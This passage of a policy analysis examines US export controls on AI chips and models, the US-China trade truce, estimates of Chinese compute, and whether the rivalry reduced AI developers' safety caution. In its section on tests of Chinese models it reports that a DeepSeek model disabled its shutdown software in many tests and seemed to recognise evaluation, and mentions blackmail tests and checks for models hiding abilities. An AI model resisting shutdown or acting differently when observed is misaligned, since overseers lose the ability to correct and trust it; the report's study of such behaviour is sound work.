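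Several explanations fit, and more than one could be true. The simplest is that Beijing thought it could still get the rule softened. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said in China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) that Chinese officials blamed the rule on divisions inside the administration and saw Trump as their best option. Xi had met Trump at the airport in Shenzhen the day after the protest, a gesture Chinese leaders very rarely make. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that their talks on 19 November were warm but left the disputes over chips and export controls open.

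Trump then lobbied Nvidia to bring Huang back, and the company did. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, told The Straits Times that the Chinese would see this as "a huge victory". He thought China had probably planned the extension before Huang's return but might have announced it a few days early to send Trump a message.

Xi also had his own reasons to want calm. The Communist Party will hold a leadership congress in 2027, and he is still purging senior officials. The bureau had not yet granted or refused any of the new licences, so nobody in Beijing could know how much damage the rule would do.

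Chinese scholars described the decision as a sign of patience. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, told The Straits Times that Beijing was giving Washington time to decide what it wanted and still had "many options". In the state newspaper Global Times, he called the extension a sign of goodwill (*China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026). Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said that China was keeping the dispute over AI chips separate from the truce, and that it "retains a re-escalation switch" in case the next American chip control goes further.

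If the ministry does nothing by 27 January, the mineral ban returns, and China can say it merely let an exception expire. It doesn't have to draft a new measure or defend one to Europe and Japan, whose anger hurt China in October 2025.

Zhou and Zhao both work for state institutions, and a government that felt too weak to retaliate would also want its inaction to be called patience. But weakness is an unlikely explanation, since China had retaliated that summer over drones and blacklists, which mattered less to it than chips. Answering a blacklist with a blacklist had left the truce intact. China may have held back over chips because the obvious response was to restore its mineral ban, which would probably have ended the truce.

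On Jervis's deterrence reading, however, China's restraint could lead officials in Washington who wanted the November rule to conclude that new controls are safe and propose another. On his spiral reading, it gives Trump a reason to hold them back. Garcia Herrero said China "needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls". But so far the American controls have accumulated without larger Chinese replies driving them, so this isn't a retaliation spiral as defined here. It could become one if China uses the switch and Washington responds.

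The deadlines fall close together.

| Date | What happens if neither government acts |
|---|---|
| 10 January 2027 | The truce expires, including tariff relief and China's pause on its October 2025 rare-earth controls |
| 19 January | The comment period on the remote-access rule ends |
| 27 January | China's pause on the mineral ban ends |
| 17 February | The 90 days for data centres already serving Chinese companies run out |

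China will have to decide whether to extend the truce before the rule affects most existing rentals. This increases its bargaining power, because it can ask for a lenient reading of the rule in exchange for an extension. But China would be agreeing to the extension before it knew whether the United States would keep its promise.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, reported in July that the United States had cut back the summit's agenda and was treating it as a setting for the meeting. Scott Kennedy of CSIS told Ganglani that the main issue was what conditions each side would set for continuing the truce, and that the talks might run right up to the January deadline. A possible obstacle is an American investigation into Chinese overproduction, which Greer expects to finish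 by the end of the year. It could lead to new tariffs, though people familiar with the plans told The Straits Times that total tariffs would stay within the levels already agreed.

### Controls on the models themselves

The United States also applied export controls to finished AI models in 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats this as part of a de facto licensing system. An executive order in June had asked developers only for voluntary access to their best models up to 30 days before release. OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

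Chip controls slow a rival's training, whereas model controls take a finished product away from its users and reduce the leading developer's sales. American export law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. A company that serves millions of people over the internet can't easily check their nationalities, which may be why an export control led to the model's withdrawal.

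The order came ten days before China listed the ten American companies, so it can't have been a response to the listing. China doesn't seem to have treated the order as hostile. Its commerce ministry's long list of complaints in August included routers and power inverters but not AI models. China had lost little, because Anthropic already refused to serve the country and, since September 2025, had also refused to serve companies with majority Chinese ownership.

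Customers in allied countries had more to lose. During a nineteen-day interruption, they saw that Washington could cut off an AI system that a hospital or bank might depend on. Similar interruptions quickly changed policy in Japan in 2010 and South Korea in 2019.

It is harder to show that the withdrawal of Anthropic's models made any government seek its own AI, because many already wanted it. The European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for large AI computing centres in February 2025, sixteen months before the withdrawal. Better evidence would be a government increasing its spending soon after June and citing the withdrawal, or spending more than similar countries that rely less on American models.

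A new national programme would start years behind, so it would put little pressure on the leader, who mainly has to watch the nearest rival. Adding teams raises the risk of disaster in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but that result assumes that all the teams draw their capabilities from the same range.

A control on American models makes foreign customers more likely to turn to open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run and alter them. No government can withdraw a model that a company has already downloaded. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the control could win Chinese developers some of the customers that the H200 policy is meant to keep for American companies. The control would also spread models whose safeguards any user can remove.

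The November rule made Washington's policy on models harder to predict. It abolished the export classification for model weights (a model's trained parameters), which the Biden administration had created in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The Trump administration had never enforced the Diffusion Rule, and Morrison Foerster notes that foreign governments and American companies had objected to it. But the Diffusion Rule gave customers a published category to consult, and the June order showed that the government could act against a model without enforcing that rule.

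## Did the controls slow or speed up Chinese AI?

The United States kept tightening its chip controls for four years, while Chinese laboratories kept releasing strong models. Both sides of the American debate cite this record. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), Jensen Huang and his allies think tighter controls only speed up China's drive for self-reliance, while Anthropic and many China hawks think the United States could lose its lead if it delays tightening them at all. Both sides can be partly right, because they are often talking about different things. The controls have had different effects on how capable Chinese models are, how much compute Chinese companies can use, and how fast China is building its own chip industry.

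### The gap between models

People usually measure the gap between American and Chinese models by how many months a Chinese model takes to match what an American one could already do. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, put the gap at about six and a half months in October 2026, according to the Russian trade publication ServerNews (*Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, 2026). Dan Wang gave six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, and Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that it could reach nine.

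These figures are close to Amodei's January 2025 estimate that DeepSeek's V3 model roughly matched American models seven to ten months older. The methods differ too much for a one-month difference to be meaningful, but Chinese developers seem to have neither caught up nor fallen much further behind as the rules tightened. A lead of this size falls between the one or two years that Aschenbrenner thought would leave room for alignment work and the one or two months that he thought would not.

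Such comparisons can only use released models, so they miss any stronger models that laboratories keep private. They also count progress that Chinese laboratories may have made partly through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Distillation saves a great deal of compute but only works while there is a stronger model to copy. The Institute for Progress considers it one of the main reasons the gap is so small.

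The case that alarmed Washington most was Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that K3 came close to the best American models on many tests and beat them on some. On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's best model on a large scale and said it had trained K3 on a cluster of Nvidia chips in Thailand. China's foreign ministry replied that Chinese AI owed its progress to self-reliance and openness. If Kratsios was right, K3 shows what a good Chinese team can do with American chips and American models to learn from, but is little evidence of what it could do without them.

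### Why a country short of compute can still make a good model

The Institute for Progress also estimated that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training AI as China. Wang puts the ratio for all kinds of compute at about seven to one. Given that disadvantage, a six-month gap looks surprisingly small.

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) offers an explanation by comparing compute to factory equipment. A company with few production lines can still build one excellent product, but it can't build many copies, serve a large market, or try out new product lines cheaply. Similarly, a laboratory with few chips can concentrate them on a single training run. DeepSeek reported that V3's final run took about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, or less than two months. A national chip shortage does little to prevent a run of that size, but it has more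 effect on how many experiments come before the run and how many people can use the model afterwards.

DeepSeek's users saw this in November 2026, when the company cut off long conversations for people who don't pay, and users complained of daily caps and a new limit on message length (Lim, 2026, *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*).

So the gap between the best AI models probably understates the effect of the controls. That gap is also what matters most in theoretical models of an AI race, where the leader's caution depends on how close the next team is, not on how many customers that team can serve.

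### Where China's compute comes from

Analysts add up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that could do as many calculations per second. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* warns that the unit ignores memory and software, which also affect how useful a chip is. It estimated in April 2026 that China had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, counting chips in China and chips rented abroad.

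The Institute for Progress expected 4.6 million by the end of 2026. Chinese companies would rent about 24% of these from data centres abroad, and about 22% would be smuggled chips, according to the Korean news report *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존* (정, 2026). The think tank made its forecast for 2027 before the November rule on remote access.

| | End of 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Total, in H100-equivalents | 4.6 million | 8.8 million |
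| Rented abroad | about 1 million | 2.8 million, nearly a third |
| Share running on American-designed chips | – | about 65% |

If all the rented chips are American designs, about another third of the 2027 total would be American chips inside China, some imported legally and some smuggled.

Estimates of how much of China's compute was smuggled are uncertain. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 was about a third of China's compute, and its highest would have been more than half. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say their data show that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. An H100 and its share of the server draw a little over a kilowatt, so that would be roughly a million H100s, close to what the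 Institute for Progress figure implies.

The controls clearly leaked, but they still made compute more expensive for Chinese companies. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that compute costs Chinese firms about 60% more than it would have without the sanctions. At that price, a fixed budget buys about five-eighths as much compute.

The November rule targets compute rented abroad, the fastest-growing part of China's total. If it stopped all such renting and changed nothing else, China would still have about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, some 30% more than a year earlier, instead of nearly twice as many. Chinese compute would keep growing, but much more slowly than American compute.

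Companies that rely on rented chips may feel the effects sooner. According to the Korean report, which cites Reuters, Zhipu ran into trouble with a model it had planned to release in November, and Moonshot expects the gap between its major models to grow from six months to more than a year if it loses access to compute abroad. Companies facing a new restriction have some reason to exaggerate the damage, particularly while their government is bargaining over it. But suppliers also reacted quickly. Nvidia reportedly told its partners to stop shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and Damac, an Emirati developer that had supplied Alibaba with computing power, cancelled a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia the day after the rule took effect.

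### More customers for Huawei, but too little memory

Before the controls, Nvidia had about 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. In February 2026, Huawei said its Ascend chips had overtaken Nvidia's in sales there. Jordamøn (2026) sees a pattern that each round of restrictions made more predictable, in which Washington cut China off, Huawei built a replacement, and Beijing was refusing the chips by the time Washington was willing to sell again.

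But overtaking Nvidia in a market where Nvidia can hardly sell is a limited achievement. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's main problem is high-bandwidth memory, which the United States restricted in December 2024. The 4% estimate includes chips made with stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory, and with Chinese-made memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. After that, Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease and the chips' weaker performance to become the limit, with Huawei three to four years behind Nvidia through 2030.

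David Feith of the Hudson Institute cites similar estimates from the Institute for Progress. Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. Feith adds that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful in 2027.

Production of the processors themselves has grown faster. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC's capacity for advanced chips would rise from 45,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027, and that Huawei would need at most 20,000 of them. A finished AI chip needs both a processor and fast memory, so extra processors don't help much without more memory.

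The shortage is visible at Huawei's main AI data centre, in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied satellite pictures of the site and estimated its computing power at about 7% of that of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. In June 2026 China had a draft plan to spend $295 billion on a national network of data centres, with 80% of the chips made in China. James (2026), in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*, doubted that Chinese factories could supply the network by 2028.

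The American controls therefore work against each other. The chip controls kept Nvidia out and gave Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought better chips, much as China's rare-earth limits led foreign manufacturers to try new suppliers. The controls on chipmaking machines and memory then stopped Huawei from serving most of those customers. Beijing also increased demand for Huawei's chips by discouraging purchases of Nvidia's.

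Rhodium Group forecasts how many times more compute the United States would have than Chinese firms, depending on American policy and the growth of Chinese chipmaking. These forecasts help weigh the claim that strict controls backfire.

| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lets Chinese firms rent from big American cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
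| Enforces strict controls on renting, smuggling and H200 sales | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Suppose Huang is right that strict controls would make Chinese chipmaking succeed. The fair comparison is then between strict controls with fast growth in Chinese chipmaking and loose controls with slow growth. Both leave the United States with five times China's compute in 2030, but strict controls give it a much larger advantage in the years before. On these numbers, the backfire argument fails for this decade. It is stronger for the years after 2030, when further American controls would have little effect on a China that made its own chips.

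### What programmers did after each control

Compute and chip output are weak evidence of how Chinese developers reacted to the controls. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for a reaction on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Programmers can "fork" a project, or repository, by copying it into their own account to use or alter. The researchers counted each repository's weekly forks around four American policy events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022 and the chip controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024.

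For each event, the researchers measured how forks changed over a five-week window, using the week before the event as the baseline. Among developers they classed as Chinese, weekly forks of language-model repositories rose by 0.143 per repository, or about one extra copy a week for every seven repositories. Among those classed as American, the rise was 0.012, or one for every 83. The difference was largest around the events that restricted advanced chips. The researchers also made the same comparison for repositories unrelated to language models and subtracted the result, so that a general rise in Chinese activity on GitHub wouldn't look like a response to the controls.

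The researchers interpret the pattern as a turn towards open-weight models to avoid depending on foreign suppliers. That is plausible, but the study shows only an association, and they describe it as one.

One problem is that the researchers had to guess where each programmer was. They assigned forks to China or the United States by the hour of the day, counting everything up to hour 17 as Chinese. GitHub's records use Coordinated Universal Time. If the researchers did not convert the times, their Chinese group covers 18 of the 24 hours, including the European working day and the morning on the American East Coast. A larger group will tend to show a larger rise in the number of forks even if its activity grows by the same percentage as the smaller group's.

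Other events in the same weeks may have affected the results. China's week-long National Day holiday began on 1 October 2022, so activity in the baseline period for that month's controls may have been unusually low, although the comparison with other repositories should correct for some of this. DeepSeek published V3 on 26 December 2024, 24 days after that month's controls, and a popular new model gives programmers plenty to copy regardless of US policy. With only four events, one or two such coincidences could change the results a great deal.

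Jin and colleagues also found that after October 2022, the number of papers by Chinese researchers on getting by with less compute, for example by compressing models, rose relative to the number by Americans. But they compared numbers of papers, and China's total output of AI papers was rising sharply, so the same pattern would appear even if the share on this topic had stayed constant.

Even if the study were perfect, an increase in forks would show only that more people are using open models, not whether the best Chinese laboratories are moving faster or by how much.

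### DeepSeek as evidence for everyone

Both sides cite DeepSeek more than any other example. It grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, and they disagree about how it made V3 and R1, the cheap models that prompted Amodei's essay on export controls.

On one reading, the controls made DeepSeek efficient. It trained both models on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to exchange data more slowly than H100s to comply with the 2022 rules. DeepSeek's engineers wrote software to work around this limit and dedicated 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to managing communication. A laboratory with H100s would have had much less reason to do this.

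DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", according to TIME. In the same interview he estimated that the best Chinese laboratories needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result, because their training methods and data were less efficient. Closing that gap would have been worth the effort even with unlimited chips. Liang's comment on the bans isn't neutral, since blaming American policy gives him an excuse for falling behind, but he had little reason to invent a shortage at a company that was hiring and raising its ambitions.

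Another reading is that DeepSeek mostly had the chips it needed. High-Flyer had reportedly acquired about 10,000 A100s before the 2022 controls, and Chinese companies could legally buy H800s until October 2023. V3 is therefore better evidence of how weak the first rule was than of what a tight one would do. Amodei thought DeepSeek had a mix of chips that were not yet banned, chips that had arrived before a ban, and chips that were probably smuggled.

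Amodei also argued that V3 was about as cheap as people should have expected, because the cost of reaching a given level of performance had been falling every year across the industry. He had an interest in saying so, but the figures support him. Jin and colleagues cite Stanford's AI Index, which found that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, before V3 existed. Most of the developers responsible for that fall could buy any chips they wanted.

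So the general trend probably explains most of DeepSeek's low costs, and the shortage explains some of its engineering. Neither shows that DeepSeek went faster than it would have with H100s. The same engineers could have used their efficient methods on better chips to train a larger model, which is what Amodei expected companies to do with any savings.

DeepSeek's more recent history is less favorable to the case for the controls. Jordamøn reports that DeepSeek, China's most capable laboratory, has begun to launch frontier models on Chinese chips. Running a finished model on Huawei's chips is much easier than training one on them, and the usage limits of November 2026 suggest that DeepSeek doesn't have enough chips even to run its models. But the software it develops for Huawei will also be available to Huawei's other customers.

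### China without the controls

China wanted to depend less on foreign technology long before October 2022. Jin and colleagues trace the goal of technological self-reliance through the five-year plans that began in 2016 and 2021, and they trace government support for open collaboration to a 2015 strategy. The Institute for Progress expects Beijing to keep up demand for Chinese chips by telling public bodies what to buy and limiting foreign chips in critical infrastructure, whatever Washington does. It concludes that American chip sales would add to China's compute without displacing domestic production.

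China's 2015 and 2016 plans are better evidence of its own ambition than the 2021 plan, which came after the ban on ZTE. But a goal in a plan is weaker evidence of resolve than the money China has committed since.

A shortage of money would also have held Chinese laboratories back without any controls. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese start-ups in particular were short of capital as well as chips. Among the largest buyers, Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025, more than four times as much. Chan's comparison can't fully separate the shortage of money from the effect of the controls, since a company that isn't allowed to buy the best chips has less reason to budget for them.

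If the sanctions raise costs by 60%, as estimated, Chinese companies spending the same amount without them would have roughly 7.4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 instead of 4.6 million, and the American advantage would be a little over four times instead of seven. The advantage might have been even smaller, because Chinese companies would probably have spent more and some of the chips they bought would otherwise have gone to American buyers. The United States would most likely have stayed ahead in compute, with Chinese models closer behind than they are now.

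The claim that American controls strengthened Chinese chipmaking is most convincing for the ban on selling chips and least convincing for the ban on selling the machines that make them. If Washington had sold Nvidia's chips freely but still blocked the best machines and memory, Huawei would have had fewer customers and no easier way to make chips for them, and Chinese chipmaking would probably be further behind. If Washington had blocked nothing, Chinese factories could have bought better equipment, but their chips would have had to compete with Nvidia's.

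Commercial rivalry would have kept the laboratories in a hurry in any of these cases. Moonshot was releasing a major model every six months, and Alibaba released more than 100 open-weight models from a single family in 2024. They compete with each other for customers and engineers in China, and also with American companies. The controls don't explain that pace, and the shortage of compute has most likely slowed it.

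The November rule could provide better evidence than the past four years, because it affects laboratories that rent chips abroad much more than those that train in China. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026, and on its old schedule a successor is due around the turn of the year. If the successor arrives a year late while laboratories with chips in China stay on schedule, the rule will have slowed Moonshot down. If every Chinese laboratory falls behind, or none does, the explanation will have to be something other than rented chips.

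## Did caution fall in Chinese and American AI development?

The chip controls seem to have slowed Chinese laboratories more than they sped them up, which weakens the third link in the suspected chain. But developers can become less careful without moving faster. A laboratory short of chips might skip tests to save compute, and American companies might cut corners out of fear of China even while China was short of chips. The last link, from the dispute to less caution, therefore needs to be tested separately.

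### Traces of caution

Safety frameworks are the easiest evidence to find. In these documents, developers set out how they will evaluate, monitor and control their most advanced models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several companies have published them voluntarily since 2023, but the frameworks differ in their danger thresholds, their testing intervals, and what the company promises to do if a model crosses a threshold. Some companies would delete the model, while others would only pause development.

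A framework costs little to publish, so conduct that costs a company money is better evidence of caution. A company that holds back a finished model for testing loses sales, and one that stops training leaves expensive chips idle. Developers seldom reveal when they finished training a model, so outsiders usually have to rely on the gap between announcement and release. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) gives some examples. OpenAI was worried about misuse of its early model GPT-2 and released the largest version 264 days after announcing it. Meta's Llama 3.1, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss came out on the day they were announced.

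The reasons officials give for their decisions are easier to find than the actual causes. An official who cites China while refusing a safety rule may have opposed the rule anyway and picked the argument most likely to persuade. If the chip dispute in particular reduced caution, caution should have dropped after rounds of retaliation, and dropped less among developers outside the dispute.

### What Chinese companies publish about safety

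The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) offers the broadest comparison. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. One reviewer, Robert Trager, co-wrote *Safety Not Guaranteed*. The earlier grades in the table come from the previous edition, *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| Company | Home | December 2025 | July 2026 | Published safety framework |
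|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | US | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | US/UK | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | US | D | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | China | D | D- | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | US | D | F | Yes |
| DeepSeek | China | D | F | No |
| Mistral | France | not graded | F | No |

None of the three Chinese companies had a framework. The reviewers thought the companies' marks mostly reflected Chinese regulation rather than anything the companies had done. They called leaving the dangers of highly advanced AI entirely to the government "complete passivity".

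The scores in the table don't divide neatly between American and Chinese companies, though. xAI, which owns the Colossus 2 data centre, scored below Z.ai and Alibaba. Mistral, which American chip controls don't target, came last. OpenAI, xAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai all slipped between the two editions, so the changes don't follow nationality either.

The grades also partly measure how much companies disclose. The reviewers relied mostly on public documents, so a company that tested carefully but published nothing would look much like one that didn't test. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reported that Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral didn't answer the institute's survey. Mistral objected that the method penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can build in their own safeguards. Axios also noted that the institute has long campaigned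 for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk.

In November 2026, Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). The framework uses "red lines" for outcomes that developers must not allow and "yellow lines" for early signs that call for stricter safeguards. Both come from an earlier framework by Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory and cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control.

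The new part covers models that anyone can download. Their developers can't watch for abuse or cut off users, and anyone who removes the safeguards can share the altered copy. Tse and colleagues conclude that open-weight developers should set lower capability thresholds for taking action than other developers do, because they have no later safeguard against a mistake.

That is sensible, and stricter than what several American companies apply to their own open models. But it is guidance for a whole sector and doesn't commit Z.ai to holding back any particular model. Tse and colleagues also say they offer no definitive answers.

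### What tests of Chinese models found

Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users on 16 July 2026 and published its weights eleven days later. In between, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute released their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). One test measured whether models could turn a known software flaw into a working attack. K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the best American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

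This result measures the models' ability, not their developers' caution. A model that is bad at hacking needs fewer safeguards, which partly excuses a developer for releasing it quickly, but that excuse may not last long. Commey cites the British institute's July finding that leading open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025. If that lag holds, the hacking skills that led Anthropic to restrict its Mythos model in 2026 will soon be available in models that no one can withdraw.

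The evidence on how a Chinese model behaves is better. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that Fangcun AI, a Beijing testing group with roots at Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash in October 2026. The model did better than DeepSeek's earlier V4 systems on blackmail and on access to dangerous tools. But when warned that a shutdown was coming, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. The figure fell to 2% when the model was explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. Fangcun added that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in ordinary use.

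DeepSeek's models therefore seem to have become somewhat safer while the chip shortage worsened. One model line isn't enough to establish a trend, and the improvement may be a by-product of making the model follow instructions better, which customers want anyway.

Chinese researchers know how to test for the dangers that worry American laboratories. In *ForesightSafety Bench*, Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a set of frontier-risk tests at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. *DeepSight* (2026), a testing toolkit, includes checks for models that hide their abilities or behave differently under evaluation. Its developers ran it on Kimi, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models, as well as GPT-5.2 and Claude. The public record contains no case of a Chinese developer delaying a release because of such a test.

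### Chinese rules and official language

China's national AI rules mostly concern what chatbots tell the public. Under the Interim Measures of July 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public must follow rules on content, privacy, labelling and incidents, and services that could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment. Commey notes that the rules don't cover research or internal use, so they wouldn't apply to a laboratory that trained a dangerous model and ran it on its own servers. Chinese regulators also can't recall weights that people abroad have already downloaded.

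The government had planned stricter rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) recounts that the final version dropped blanket licensing before release, along with a demand for truthful output that no developer could have met. Reuters thought Beijing wanted to support the industry. The change came in the same month as the gallium licences and nine months after the first American chip controls, so the dispute may have made China less careful. But it also came eight months after ChatGPT launched, when Chinese companies had a commercial race to join. The final version kept the content rules, which matter most to the Communist Party.

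Abiri thinks that Chinese leaders, like American ones, treat AI as a contest they must not lose. But he calls China's deregulation narrower than America's and admits that the evidence is circumstantial because the government deliberates in private. In April 2025, three weeks after the rare-earth licences, Xi told the Politburo to master "high-end microchips and foundational software" and warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges". The first remark is what one would expect from a leader whose country has lost access to chips, and neither remark mentions superintelligence.

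The Astral Codex Ten blog essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a "fast follow" strategy in which China accepts being a year or two behind in models, develops its own chips, and tries to win by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons sooner. A government that expected the first superintelligence to decide the race would be unlikely to accept that delay. The essay names DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as a notable exception among Chinese AI leaders, most of whom do not hold that expectation. If the essay is right, the chip controls have pushed Beijing towards self-sufficiency but have not yet persuaded it to take big risks to reach superintelligence first. A company whose leader believes in that race might still take those risks without being told to.

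### Does a shortage of chips crowd out safety work?

Testing for dangerous abilities costs roughly the same for a small developer as for a large one, so it takes a bigger share of a small budget. Astral Codex Ten estimates that two leading testing groups, METR and Apollo Research, have yearly budgets of about $5 million and $15 million, and guesses that a large company might spend $25 million to do the same work itself. That is about a thousandth of the $25 billion or more it would cost to train a model like GPT-6, but about four times the $6 million that DeepSeek reportedly spent on a training run.

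The comparison exaggerates the burden on DeepSeek, which spent much more in total than the cost of one run. Fangcun ran its 34 evaluations through the public interface, with no money or free compute from DeepSeek. A company also needs no chips to write a safety framework or protect whistleblowers. Alibaba has a far larger budget than Z.ai but scored almost the same.

A chip shortage could matter more for safeguards that need more compute as usage grows, such as a second model that checks every conversation for signs of misuse. DeepSeek was already rationing its free users in November 2026, so any chip it used for monitoring couldn't be used to serve them. Developers in both countries say little about how they divide their compute, so it's hard to know whether this happens. I'd guess it does to some extent but explains only a small part of the difference in the grades, given how badly xAI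 did with plenty of chips.

### China as a reason to refuse rules in Washington

American officials are much more explicit. When Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, the White House said the order's requirements would threaten American technological leadership. Trump's replacement order called for a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The resulting AI Action Plan of July 2025 aimed to speed up innovation and reduce federal scrutiny.

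The same argument appeared in the fight over state laws. When he announced a hearing in May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation". Two weeks after the hearing, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters of the ban warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China, but it never became law. Abiri found that companies made this argument too. OpenAI told the government that a patchwork of state laws could weaken America's lead, and warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models.

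The China argument often seems to have served people who disliked regulation for other reasons. The 2024 Republican platform had already promised to repeal Biden's order on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. David Sacks, who shaped much of Trump's AI policy, opposed safety rules in the name of the race while also working to loosen chip controls, as Astral Codex Ten points out. That would be an odd combination for someone chiefly afraid of Chinese AI, but it doesn't prove bad faith, since Sacks may have sincerely believed that selling American chips would keep China dependent on them.

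September 2026 was a harder test, because this time the companies were asking for restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. He wanted democratic governments to coordinate safety standards and negotiate with China. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him, and Elon Musk indicated that he agreed.

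Trump rejected a slowdown within days. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, quotes him calling the concerns "a hoax" and saying of the American lead over China, "I want to keep it that way". House Speaker Mike Johnson said the country could not have a moratorium without losing its edge over China, and that companies could regulate themselves (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, reports that European governments also ruled out halting AI.

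Trump's reasoning is a problem for supporters of chip controls. Aschenbrenner expected a lead to give the United States time for safety work, but Trump wanted to protect the lead by not slowing down. This supports the objection of Rendall and his co-authors that Trump's government would not use a lead for safety.

The rivalry may also lower caution through open-weight models. A House Homeland Security Committee report (2026), published four days after the November rule on rented chips, found that American businesses were already using Chinese open-weight models widely because they were cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best. Its first group of recommendations was for building an American alternative. If American companies compete by publishing the weights of stronger models, they cannot withdraw those models later. They can still test them before release, as OpenAI did when it tried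 to retrain gpt-oss for harmful purposes.

### Decisions that went the other way

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025 despite the talk of a race. The law makes the largest developers publish safety policies and describe how they secure unreleased models against theft, and it protects employees who report violations. In June 2026 Trump himself signed the order on voluntary review of new models, and his government made Anthropic withdraw two models over fears about their safeguards. The government had to use export-control law to do this because, as Garekar notes, no federal law deals specifically with AI safety.

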